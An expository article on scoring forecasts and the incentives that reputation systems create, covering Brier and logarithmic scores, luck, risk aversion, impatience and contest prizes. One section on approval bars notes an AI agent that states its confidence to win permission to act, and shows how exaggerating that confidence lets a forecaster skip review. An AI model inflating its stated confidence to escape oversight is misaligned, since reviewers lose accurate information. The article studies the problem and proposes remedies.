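# Reputation for accurate prediction and the incentives it creates

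## How predictions are scored and how scores become a reputation

In a reputation system for forecasters, somebody checks predictions against what happened, keeps the results, and rewards those with good results with standing, work, money or influence. The forecasters may be people, firms or AI systems. Weather services have graded their forecasters for over a century, and intelligence agencies took up the idea later. From 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the United States intelligence community, asked volunteers in a forecasting tournament 100 to 150 questions a year (*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, 2014). Public websites now run similar contests for anyone with an account.

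Scoring predictions is meant to encourage accurate forecasts and show whose forecasts to trust. But a forecaster can also improve her reputation without knowing more about the future. She can choose which questions to answer, report probabilities that differ from what she believes, publicize only some of her predictions, or try to influence the event itself. Statisticians have a good way to discourage misreported probabilities, but it depends on conditions that real reputation systems often don't meet.

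### From a forecast to a record

Suppose a forecaster says on Monday evening that there is a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday. Her prediction consists of an event (rain, at a certain place, on Tuesday) and a number, 0.7. The outcome is what happened, which the scorer records as 1 for rain or 0 for no rain. The resolution source is the measurement, publication or ruling that determines which number the scorer records. For rain, it might be a gauge at the airport. If it rains in town but not at the gauge, the scorer records a 0.

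Political and economic questions take more judgment to settle. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open generally settles questions from credible press reports or from a data source named in the question. It uses the first published figure, ignoring later revisions unless the question provides otherwise, and it makes the final decision. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which language models wrote and settled 1,499 questions. A manual check of a sample of 100 found four mistakes. Two answers were reversed, and the system answered two questions that should have been annulled. Because of such errors, even an honestly kept record contains some false outcomes.

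A forecaster's record is the set of her past predictions with their outcomes and scores. Its value as evidence of her accuracy depends on who kept it. If on Monday she gives a third party a 70% forecast of rain, and the third party scores it whether or not it rains, the prediction is verified. It is self-reported if she controls the wording, the logging or the disclosure, as when she mentions on Wednesday that she had expected the rain. Good Judgment Open does not let users delete a forecast or withdraw from a question, because people would otherwise erase forecasts that were about to score badly.

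### Scores under which honesty pays

The most common score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), an article by a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau. Brier complained that a forecaster who knows the scoring formula may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, and may end up forecasting something other than what she expects. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system". He argued that a scoring scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He thought this was difficult and perhaps impossible to achieve in general, but claimed to have done it for forecasts expressed as probabilities.

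(Brier's "hedging" covers any report that a forecaster picks for the sake of the score. In the narrower sense now useful, hedging means reporting a probability nearer to 50%, or to the crowd, than one believes, so as to reduce the spread of one's score. Exaggeration is the opposite: a report nearer to 0% or 100% than one believes.)

For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is the squared gap between the report r and the outcome y:

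Brier score = (r − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for certainty in the wrong outcome. Some published scores are twice as large because they use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". Good Judgment Open still uses that formula, so a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.18 there, and the worst possible score is 2.

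The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As a penalty, it is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so the 70% forecaster gets 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. It differs from the Brier score most at the extremes. Metaculus, a forecasting site, bases all its scores on the logarithm. Its *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. She gains 0.009 if she is right and loses a further 2.3 if she is wrong. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so the site limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

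Both scores are proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the definition: under a proper scoring rule no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief, and under a strictly proper rule every other report has a higher one. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes and r the one she reports. She expects to pay (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so

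expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= p − 2pr + r²
= p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on r. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r = p. If a forecaster's belief is 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 to look decisive raises this to 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. Reporting 0.5 to play safe raises it by the same amount, since under the Brier score only the distance from the belief matters. The logarithmic score penalizes the two misreports differently, with an expected penalty of 0.69 for reporting 0.5 and 0.76 for reporting 0.9, compared with 0.61 for an honest report.

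It is easy to design a score without this property by accident. A natural choice is to reward the forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened. Her reward is r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not, so she expects pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). This is a straight line in r that slopes upwards whenever p is above one half, so her best report is then 100%. A forecaster who believes 70% expects 0.58 if she reports 70% and 0.70 if she reports 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) works through the same example with three kinds of weather, where a forecaster who believes 70% sunny, 20% cloudy and 10% rainy expects 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she reports certain sunshine. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) lists this linear score among the improper scores still in common use.

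Brier illustrated how a forecaster with no skill would score, using ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, the best score possible for any constant forecast. A forecaster who knows only how often it rains therefore does best by giving that frequency as the forecast every time. When the Weather Bureau tried the score on real six-hour rain forecasts, some of the staff objected. Brier attributed their objections to misunderstanding or to disillusionment at finding how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence.

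Properness alone does not determine which score to use. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives an example of such a disagreement over a single football match. One forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss; another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The logarithmic score favours the second forecaster, who gave the win more probability. The Brier score narrowly favours the first, because it also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between a draw and a loss. If an event has only two possible outcomes, the two scores rank the forecasters the same way on that event.

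### Calibration and relative scores

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Brier's article includes an early example of poor calibration. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain followed in only half of the cases where the forecast was 80% or higher, and in 40% of those where it was between 60% and 79%. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. The Brier score already penalizes poor calibration. *Calibeating* (2022) describes how the score splits into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Calibration by itself is a weak test, since anyone can come close to it by forecasting the long-run frequency of rain every day.

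A relative score compares a forecaster with others on the same question, because raw scores from different places are not comparable. A forecaster who knows only the climate averages a Brier score of 0.25 where it rains on half of all days, but 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. MacKay concludes that scores cannot be compared fairly across tournaments with different events. Good Judgment Open subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from the forecaster's own and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. Metaculus's Peer score is the forecaster's average advantage over every other forecaster on the question, measured in logarithmic points times 100, so the scores on any one question add up to zero.

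In the rain example, if the crowd says 50%, it scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. The 70% forecaster beats the crowd by 0.16 if it rains and loses by 0.24 if it does not. If her belief is right, she beats it by 0.04 on average, which is the square of the difference between the crowd's probability and the true one. On a single question, she still does best by reporting her true belief after the crowd's score is subtracted, because she cannot affect that score. If the crowd says 65%, her average advantage is only 0.0025 per question.

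### How much of a record is luck

Margins that small take a long time to distinguish from luck. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. Forecaster A always reports 50% and scores 0.25 on every question. Forecaster B reports 40% or 60% at random, scoring 0.16 when the error is towards the outcome and 0.36 when it is away from it, with equal chances. B's average penalty is 0.26, only 0.01 worse than A's, but its standard deviation per question is 0.1, ten times the difference in skill.

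Over N independent questions, the expected gap in total score grows as 0.01 × N, while the standard deviation grows as 0.1 × √N. After 100 questions, both are 1. A then has about an 84% chance of being ahead, and B, who is worse on every question, leads in roughly one case in six. (These figures count a tie as half a win, and ties happen here about one time in twenty.) For A to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected gap must reach 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 270 questions. MacKay extends the same calculation to 400 questions, where B still has about a 2% chance of being ahead.

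The number of questions needed is proportional to the inverse square of the error. If B is off by 0.2, fewer than 70 questions are enough for 95% confidence; if B is off by 0.05, it takes nearly 1,100. Luck matters most when the true probabilities are close to 50%. If they are all 90%, the same error of 0.1 shows up with 95% confidence after roughly 100 questions. These figures assume that the questions are independent, which is a generous assumption. Ten questions about one storm give much less information than ten questions about ten storms, so Metaculus typically reduces the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments.

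Large fields make it even harder to identify the best forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 questions with 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate never won. He explains that the top forecasters make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same score, while the weaker ones' scores vary more and a few of them get lucky. The result depends on the set-up, since accuracy mattered more when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous also notes that real forecasters working from the same evidence probably make correlated errors, which his model excludes. Still, real contests can be just as close. MacKay won his own department's World Cup tournament by an average margin of 0.002 over 64 matches. By his rule of thumb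 a convincing win needs about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

There is still evidence of skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) describes a growing body of research in which forecasters with accurate records tend to keep them. For an organiser with enough resources, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, posing 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and picking the top 2%. The arithmetic above is compatible with that advice if the aim is to pick a better-than-average group, but it gives little support for ranking the forecasters within that group.

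### What a good record buys

The cheapest way to reward accuracy is with a place on a leaderboard. Volunteers in the IARPA tournament received $150 for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. The most accurate earned status. A public leaderboard listed the 20 best scores, and according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the top 1% each year received the title "super-forecaster". Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament, still uses the title and lets top performers on its open site compete to become professional Superforecasters.

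A good forecasting record can also lead to paid work. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* pays a group made up mainly of its most accurate and engaged forecasters for eight to ten hours of forecasting a month. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that recruiters have used rankings on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, to hire the people behind the best models. A less visible reward is more weight in a combined forecast. According to the forum post *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, Metaculus has used internal reputation scores to compute one of the combined forecasts it publishes. An organisation can go further and let a person or AI system with a good enough record issue a warning or commit money without anyone's approval.

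### Four choices that properness leaves open

The three-line proof assumes that somebody has already chosen the question, that the score will count whatever it turns out to be, that the forecaster cares about the score's expected value, and that nothing she does affects p. Without these assumptions, even a forecaster who never states a probability she does not believe still has four choices to make.

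A forecaster can choose which questions to answer. An honest 70% forecast of rain receives an average penalty of 0.21, and an honest 95% forecast receives less than 0.05. If people judge her by her average penalty, the quickest way to improve it is to forecast in a drier season, when the outcome is more certain.

A forecaster can also choose which predictions to show. A proper scoring rule makes her true belief the best report only if her score counts whether Tuesday is wet or dry. If she publishes a score of 0.09 and leaves out a 0.49, the average of her published scores is a poor measure of her skill, and reporting her true belief is no longer her best strategy. Only a record of verified predictions prevents this, and only for the questions she entered.

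Whoever pays forecasters decides how to convert their scores into rewards. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, distinguish the objective a platform writes down from the reward its forecasters actually pursue. The proof that honest reports maximize the expected score applies to the reward only if the reward is proportional to the score. MacKay notes that a weather forecaster's bonus has to rise in step with her score and must not depend on passing a threshold. Witkowski and colleagues observe that payment by proper score is rare outside laboratories. Most real schemes rank people and reward those at the top, which makes overconfident reports attractive. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by their summed Peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. It calls this arrangement essentially proper when a tournament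 has enough independent questions.

The last choice is whether to influence the outcome. Nobody can do much about Tuesday's rain, but a builder who gives her own project a 70% chance of finishing by June can affect whether it does. If she honestly reports her probability p, her expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.21 at 70% to 0.09 at 90% and to zero at 0% and 100%. She can reach zero by working harder until success is certain, or by making sure the project fails and predicting the failure. A forecaster who can't influence the event may still be able to influence the resolution source, as the person who reads the rain gauge can.

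## When the reward is not proportional to the score

Under a proper score, a forecaster gets her best average score by reporting what she believes. The same proof applies to her reward if she receives a fixed amount plus a constant multiple of her score. It still applies if she has other money at stake in the event, as long as she cares only about her average income, because her report does not change that money. Under most other arrangements the proof fails, and her best report differs from her belief by an amount that can often be calculated.

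Several of these cases share one piece of algebra. Suppose that a Brier penalty counts w₁ times over if the event happens and w₀ times over if it does not. A forecaster who believes p and reports r then expects to pay

p·w₁(1 − r)² + (1 − p)·w₀r²

which is lowest at

r = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀)

If the weights are equal, they cancel and r = p. If they differ, she does best to report the odds she believes multiplied by w₁/w₀. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain, but who minds a penalty twice as much on a dry day, should report 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or about 54%. The logarithmic score gives the same formula. Unequal weights can come from her attitude to risk, impatience or public attention, even if nobody planned them.

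### Risk aversion

Suppose an organiser pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports it gets $91 if it rains and $51 if it stays dry, which averages $79. If she reports 60% instead, she gets $84 or $64, which averages $78. Her average payment falls by one dollar, but the gap between the two possible payments halves from $40 to $20. If she reported 50%, she would get $75 whether or not it rained.

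A risk-averse forecaster hedges because she will accept a lower average payment in exchange for a smaller spread. Under the Brier score, the gap between her payments shrinks in direct proportion to the misreport, but the expected loss grows with its square, so a small hedge reduces the spread with little loss. How much she hedges depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her. If every doubling of her payment is worth the same to her and she has no other income, her best report is about 62%, which lowers her average payment by 58 cents. An extra dollar matters more to her on a dry day, when she has less, so the dry-day penalty gets more weight in the formula. When her belief is below 50%, she raises her report for the same reason.

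In *Eliciting Beliefs*, a 2010 working paper published in the *European Economic Review* in 2013, Armantier and Treich proved that this pull towards 50% occurs under every proper score that pays the same for both outcomes when the forecaster reports 50%. They also showed that paying more does not necessarily reduce the pull. A larger payment makes the forecaster richer, but it also puts more money at risk. If people become less willing to risk a given share of their income as it grows, higher pay moves their reports closer to 50%.

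Risk aversion also lets a forecaster's outside interests affect her report. Suppose the forecaster in the example also receives a $50 bonus if it rains. The bonus already makes her better off on wet days, so she lowers her report from 62% to about 55% to insure herself against dry ones. If she can bet on rain, her forecast may become useless. Armantier and Treich showed that a forecaster who can bet at even money reports exactly 50% across a range of beliefs. When her belief changes within that range, she changes the size of her bet instead of her report. If a winning bet pays a profit of three times the stake, the constant report is 25%.

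To test these predictions, Armantier and Treich ran an experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009, partly because the exchange rate allowed them to offer large sums. Their 301 participants were current or former university students. Each saw 30 possible results of a roll of two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities from 3% to 90%, and chose one of 149 pairs of payments for each. The experimenters had computed the payments from a quadratic score, so each choice amounted to a probability report, although the instructions never mentioned probabilities. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could measure how far each report was from the honest one.

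The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. A third group made its choices as if playing for those larger sums but received a flat fee. Two groups got a bonus if the event occurred, 2,000 francs in one group and 8,000 in the other. The last two groups received 2,000 francs that they could bet on the event. A winning bet paid back twice the stake in one group and four times the stake in the other.

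The control group overstated the probability of unlikely events and understated the probability of likely ones, with the crossover near 50%. Reports in the high-pay group were more biased, while those in the flat-fee group were less biased but noisier. Participants with a bonus reported lower probabilities, especially for likely events, and the larger bonus lowered them more. Those who could bet tended to bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them than the control group did.

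These effects generally went in the predicted direction, but the theory predicted their size less well. With fourfold returns, for example, the reports should have crossed the true probabilities at 25%, but they crossed at slightly above 40%. The bias was also larger when the odds were harder to work out, as when participants had to judge the sum of the two dice, even though the true probabilities were the same. Ordinary risk aversion does not predict that difference, so some of the pull towards 50% probably came from uncertainty about the odds.

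Outside the laboratory, an organiser seldom knows what else a forecaster has at stake, and so usually can't correct her reports for it. Armantier and Treich point out that payments for predictions are likely to be small compared with a forecaster's interest in the stock market or in the future of her industry.

### Paying in lottery tickets

In theory, the organiser can remedy the effect of risk aversion by rewarding a better score with a better chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than with more money. Suppose the prize is $100 and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% gives her a 91% chance of winning if it rains and a 51% chance if it does not, or 79% overall. Reporting 60% gives her 78% overall. She receives either $100 or nothing, so she cannot hedge towards a payment in between. However much she dislikes risk, she should prefer the higher chance of winning,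 and the honest report maximizes it. Armantier and Treich add that the method removes the effect of bonuses and side bets only if the organiser also pays those in chances of winning the prize.

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested a widely used version of this scheme, the binarized scoring rule, on undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each participant learned the probability that the computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and was then asked to report that probability for a chance to win $8. All participants were told that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. Some also saw exactly how each possible report would change their chances.

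Participants who saw those figures gave a wrong answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true probability was not 50%, 28% of the first group's reports erred toward 50%, compared with 6% of the second group's. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

The figures in the payment table may have tempted participants to shade their reports towards 50%. When the true probability of a red urn is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The second change is much bigger, but it applies only one time in five, so the overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point. Giving participants a calculator that worked out the overall chance removed the systematic pull towards 50%, although about a third of the reports were still wrong. In another version,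 Danz and colleagues dropped the forecasting task and asked participants to choose among the pairs of chances. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

Repeated feedback can have the same effect on forecasters as publishing the scoring formula, even if they are told only that honesty is in their interest. Danz and colleagues gave one group no figures in advance and showed them their chances of winning after each round. False reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. A forecasting site that scores its users for years can't expect them to stay unaware of the incentives.

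### A bar that the report must clear

Sometimes a forecast brings a reward before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a weather office lets a forecaster issue storm warnings without a supervisor's review if she is confident enough. The office wants her to do this only when she believes the chance of a storm is at least 80%. It scores every forecast with the Brier score, whether or not it let her issue the warning. She values the permission as much as a 0.01 improvement in her score.

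If the office sets the bar at a report of 0.8, a forecaster who believes 0.75 can avoid a review by reporting 0.8 instead. The exaggeration adds (0.8 − 0.75)² = 0.0025 to her expected penalty, but avoiding the review is worth 0.01 to her. Since 0.1² = 0.01, a forecaster gains by exaggerating whenever her belief is less than 0.1 below the bar, so everyone who believes more than 0.7 passes.

If the office moves the bar to 0.9, the same calculation shows that everyone who believes more than 0.8 passes. A forecaster at 0.75 would have to add 0.15² = 0.0225 to her expected penalty, which is more than the permission is worth, so she reports honestly and accepts the review. A forecaster at 0.85 would add only 0.0025, so she reports 0.9. A forecaster above 0.9 has no reason to exaggerate. The office now gives permission to exactly the forecasters it wanted, but those with beliefs between 0.8 and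 0.9 all report 0.9.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) models this kind of conflict. A decision maker acts on a forecast from an expert who has preferences about the action. Her payoff is her score plus the value to her of the resulting decision. Without a suitable scoring rule, she has an incentive to misreport to get the decision she prefers, and the decision maker then chooses badly. Boutilier changes the scoring rule to compensate for her interest in the decision. In the storm example, the office could deduct 0.01 points from a forecaster whenever it gives her permission. The deduction would cancel the value of the permission to her, so she would report honestly and the bar could stay at 0.8.

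That remedy requires the decision maker to control the scoring and to deduct something the forecaster values. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers a decision maker who can do neither. The score is fixed, perhaps because another organisation runs it, and the decision maker can choose only how approval depends on the report. One of the paper's applications is an AI agent that states its confidence to get permission to act. The paper proves that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the best approval rule makes some forecasters misreport.

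Suppose, as the mildest case, that the chance of approval rises in a straight line with the report, so that the office approves a report of 60% with probability 0.6 and a report of 90% with probability 0.9. With a stake of 0.01, every forecaster would exaggerate by 0.005, except those already too close to 100%. The office could subtract 0.005 to recover each forecaster's belief, but it would still approve many forecasters who believe 60% and refuse some who believe 90%. To approve everyone whose belief is above 80% and nobody below, it needs a rule that bends or jumps, which gives forecasters whose beliefs are near that point a reason to report a number past it.

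Lovén and Tarkoma then showed that the decision maker can allow for the exaggeration in advance. The right bar is the report at which the cost of exaggerating, for a forecaster exactly at the desired cut-off, equals the value of approval. For the Brier score that gives

bar = desired cut-off + √(value of approval)

which is 0.8 + √0.01 = 0.9 in the example. The same principle works for every strictly proper score, though the distance differs. With the logarithmic score and approval worth 0.01 logarithmic points, the bar belongs at about 0.852. The decision maker does not need to know how many forecasters hold which beliefs.

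The office could also raise the approval rate gradually instead of jumping from never to always at the bar. If it approved nobody below 0.85, everyone from 0.9, and a steadily rising share in between, forecasters would still sort themselves correctly. With any gentler straight-line rise to full approval at 0.9, some forecasters just above 0.8 would stop short of full approval, although Lovén and Tarkoma found that the loss is very small if the slope is only slightly too low.

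A bar works only if permission is worth little enough to the forecaster. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.8 can exaggerate at most by reporting 100%, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to her expected penalty. If permission is worth more than that, no bar can keep out everyone below 0.8. At a value of 0.09, for example, everyone above 0.7 would be willing to report 100%. The office could approve only four in nine reports of 100%, which would lower the expected value of making one to 0.04 and restore the cut-off at 0.8, but it would then refuse more than half of the forecasters it wants to approve. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because a report of 100% carries an infinite penalty if the event doesn't happen.

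The theorem also assumes that the decision maker knows what approval is worth to the forecaster, that the two deal with each other only once, and that the forecaster's belief is a single probability for a yes-or-no event. The first assumption looks the hardest to satisfy. If the office sets its bar at 0.9 but approval is worth 0.04, everyone whose belief is above 0.7 passes again. If approval is worth 0.0025, forecasters with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.85 fail. No single bar is correct for a group of forecasters who value approval differently.

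Even when the sorting is perfect, the reports are poor information for anyone else. An emergency planner who reads "90%" as a 90% chance of a storm will prepare for too many storms. Lovén and Tarkoma therefore distinguish decisions that need only a correct yes or no from uses that rely on the number itself, such as averaging several forecasts or setting an insurance premium. Detecting the exaggeration from the outcomes also takes time. As with differences in skill, an exaggeration half as large takes roughly four times as many forecasts to detect.

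### Rewards that arrive sooner for one outcome

A forecaster may also prefer to be paid soon. This doesn't discourage honesty if the payment date is fixed, as it is for a forecast of tomorrow's rain. But if one outcome would settle the question earlier than the other, an impatient forecaster gives more weight to the payment they would receive under that outcome.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, use a best-of-three series between Alice and Bob to explain the problem. Alice has won the first match. If she wins the second, the series ends and the organiser scores the forecasts at once. Otherwise everyone waits for the third match. Bob can win the series only in the third match, so a forecast that Alice will win may be confirmed after the second match but cannot be refuted until the third.

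Suppose a forecaster gives Alice a 20% chance of winning in the second match and a 30% chance of winning in the third, 50% in total. She discounts the later payment at a rate of 50%, so a penalty after the second match counts 1.5 times as much to her as the same penalty after the third. If she reports r, her expected discounted penalty is

0.2 × 1.5 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × (1 − r)² + 0.5 × r²
= 0.6(1 − r)² + 0.5r²

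which is lowest at r = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. The honest report was 0.5. If the organiser had asked whether Bob would win, her best report would have been about 0.455. She is equally dishonest in both cases, but the first answer is too high and the second too low.

The effect is stronger over long periods. Hoga and Lehmann extended the argument to forecasts of when an event will happen, scored by a rule that adds up Brier penalties across all possible dates. Suppose a volcano is certain to erupt in the next ten years and is equally likely to do so at any time. A forecaster who discounts the future continuously at 10% a year does best to report a 62% chance of an eruption in the first five years, though she believes the chance is 50%. As her discount rate grows without limit, her best forecast shifts all the probability to the earliest possible date.

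To see whether real forecasters behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann examined 2,005 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, collected in August 2024. The site awards points shortly after its moderators settle a question. Hoga and Lehmann classified the questions by hand. For 775, the date of the answer was fixed in advance, as with who would control the United States Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could settle early only if the event happened, as with whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. The main comparison excluded the other 432, which were ambiguous or could settle early only if the event was ruled out. They also excluded questions whose deadlines had not yet passed, since any that had already settled would mostly be those where something happened unexpectedly soon.

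Hoga and Lehmann could not observe what the forecasters believed, so they compared calibration. Events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions but only 17.1% of the time on questions that could resolve early. Different people might have chosen the two kinds of question, so the main analysis compared each forecaster's calibration on the two kinds. It covered 202 people who had each made at least 80 predictions of each kind on at least 40 different events. Hoga and Lehmann also weighted the predictions to balance their topics, because elections usually have fixed dates and technical breakthroughs do not.

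The difference remained. According to the fitted model, an event with a 30% chance of happening received an average forecast of 32.9% if its date was fixed and 36.4% if it could happen early. For an event with a 70% chance, the average forecast was about 70% with a fixed date and 79% without one. (Because the model is a straight line, it gives impossible values for some very likely events, such as an average forecast of 100.4% for events without a fixed date that happen 90% of the time.) Poor calibration added about 0.011 to the average Brier score on questions that could resolve early, compared with 0.0023 on the others.

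This is good evidence that forecasters overestimate events that can happen early, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason, because people might expect too much to happen. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts tend to be too low on the few Metaculus questions that ask whether something will *not* happen, and that a mental bias is unlikely to reverse with the wording. That answers the suggestion that people are biased towards saying yes, but it does not rule out a bias towards expecting change, which would make them overestimate the chance that a government will fall and underestimate the chance that it will survive.

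The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. By the weighting formula, moving a forecaster from 70% to 79% requires w₁/w₀ to be about 1.6, so a reward for an event that happened would have to be worth about 60% more to her, on average, than a reward at the deadline. That would take remarkable impatience, since half of the forecasts in the sample had horizons of 118 days or less. Hoga and Lehmann instead suspect that their data understate the distortion, because people like to be honest and may not fully understand the scoring. They suggest a controlled experiment as the next step, and one that varied only the payment date could settle the matter.

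The simplest repair they discuss is to pay everybody on the same date. If the organiser waits until after the third match whatever happens in the second, the forecaster's best report returns to 0.5. Paying more for later resolutions would also work, but only if the organiser knew each forecaster's discount rate. A common payment date works less well for long questions, since a forecaster may not care about a reward twenty years away. It also doesn't change informal rewards. A commentator who predicts a war that breaks out the following week gets credit that week, but there is no comparable moment for crediting one who predicts continued peace.

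### Attention after dramatic events

A commentator who predicts peace may never get credit for it. Lerch and colleagues (2017), whose work Hoga and Lehmann discuss, called a related problem the "forecaster's dilemma". People look back to see who predicted an extreme event, such as the 2008 financial crisis, but few check the forecasts after an uneventful year. If people judge forecasts only after disasters, a forecaster who always predicts disaster appears more accurate than a skilled one.

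Suppose the true chance of a financial crisis is 5% a year, and the public always checks forecasts after a crisis (w₁ = 1) but after only one quiet year in ten (w₀ = 0.1). A forecaster who wants a good average score on the forecasts that get checked should report 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. If nobody ever checks after a quiet year, her best report is 100%. This is true even if she is patient and risk-neutral and the public applies a proper score to every forecast it checks.

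The damage to the record can be just as large. Over twenty years with one crisis, a skilled forecaster might give a crisis a 3% chance in each quiet year and 30% in the year it happens, while an alarmist gives 100% every year. In the crisis year, the skilled forecaster's Brier score is 0.49 and the alarmist's is a perfect 0, but over all twenty years the skilled forecaster averages about 0.025 and the alarmist 0.95.

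An organiser can prevent this by scoring every forecast, including those for years in which nothing happened. If that is too much work, she can score a sample chosen using only information available before the outcome. For example, she might score only the years in which forecasters disagreed strongly. Each forecast then has the same chance of being checked whether or not the event happens, so the weights stay equal and forecasters still do best by reporting honestly.

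Looking for people who "saw it coming" after a crisis can select for poor judgment, even when nobody has changed a forecast to get noticed. Suppose 90 of 100 forecasters are careful, and each had a 10% chance of predicting this particular crisis. The other ten are alarmists who predict a crisis every year. On average, nine careful forecasters and all ten alarmists will have predicted it. Someone who hires at random from those nineteen is more likely than not to get an alarmist, although alarmists make up only a tenth of the field.

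## Rankings and prizes: exaggerating and hedging to win

Most forecasting contests reward only the best total scores. A contestant who cares only about winning the prize is no better off losing narrowly than losing badly, so she will accept a worse average score if that improves her chance of beating the others.

Witkowski and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasters and one question. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects her rival to report 90%. If she reports 80%, she gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she gets the better score if the event happens, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80%. Reporting 91% instead of 80% adds only 0.0121 to her expected Brier penalty.

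Many forecasters care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who each receive a proper score plus a bonus for beating the other, and found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate. In the example above, moving just past 90% worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.01 but raises her chance of the bonus by 0.6. She therefore gains by exaggerating even for a small bonus, as long as it is worth more than about 0.017 on the Brier scale.

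A forecaster who exaggerates in this way can look overconfident even when her beliefs are perfectly calibrated. If she reports 95% whenever she believes 80%, only 80% of the events she gave 95% will happen. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that a decision maker who knows how much she exaggerates can correct for it, as the weather office could with its storm warnings.

The incentive to report certainty grows with the number of contestants. If ten people all believe that an event has a 70% chance and all say so, each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them switches to 71%, she wins alone whenever the event happens, so her chance rises to 70%. The others can do the same, and people stop gaining by changing their reports only when seven report 100% and three report 0%. Each then has a 10% chance again. Someone who switched from 100% to 0% would have a 7.5% chance, because four people would share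 the 30% chance that the event doesn't happen. Someone who switched from 0% to 100% would have an 8.75% chance, because eight people would share the 70% chance that it does. Anyone who switched to a number in between would lose to whichever group turned out to be right.

*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves a general version of this result for contestants who all know the true probabilities. If there are enough contestants, then in every equilibrium where nobody randomizes, they all report only 0% or 100% on each question. At least one contestant picks each possible combination of outcomes, and whoever happens to pick the right one wins. Covering every combination takes at least 1,024 contestants for ten questions and about a million for twenty, so the theorem fits short contests with many entrants better than long tournaments.

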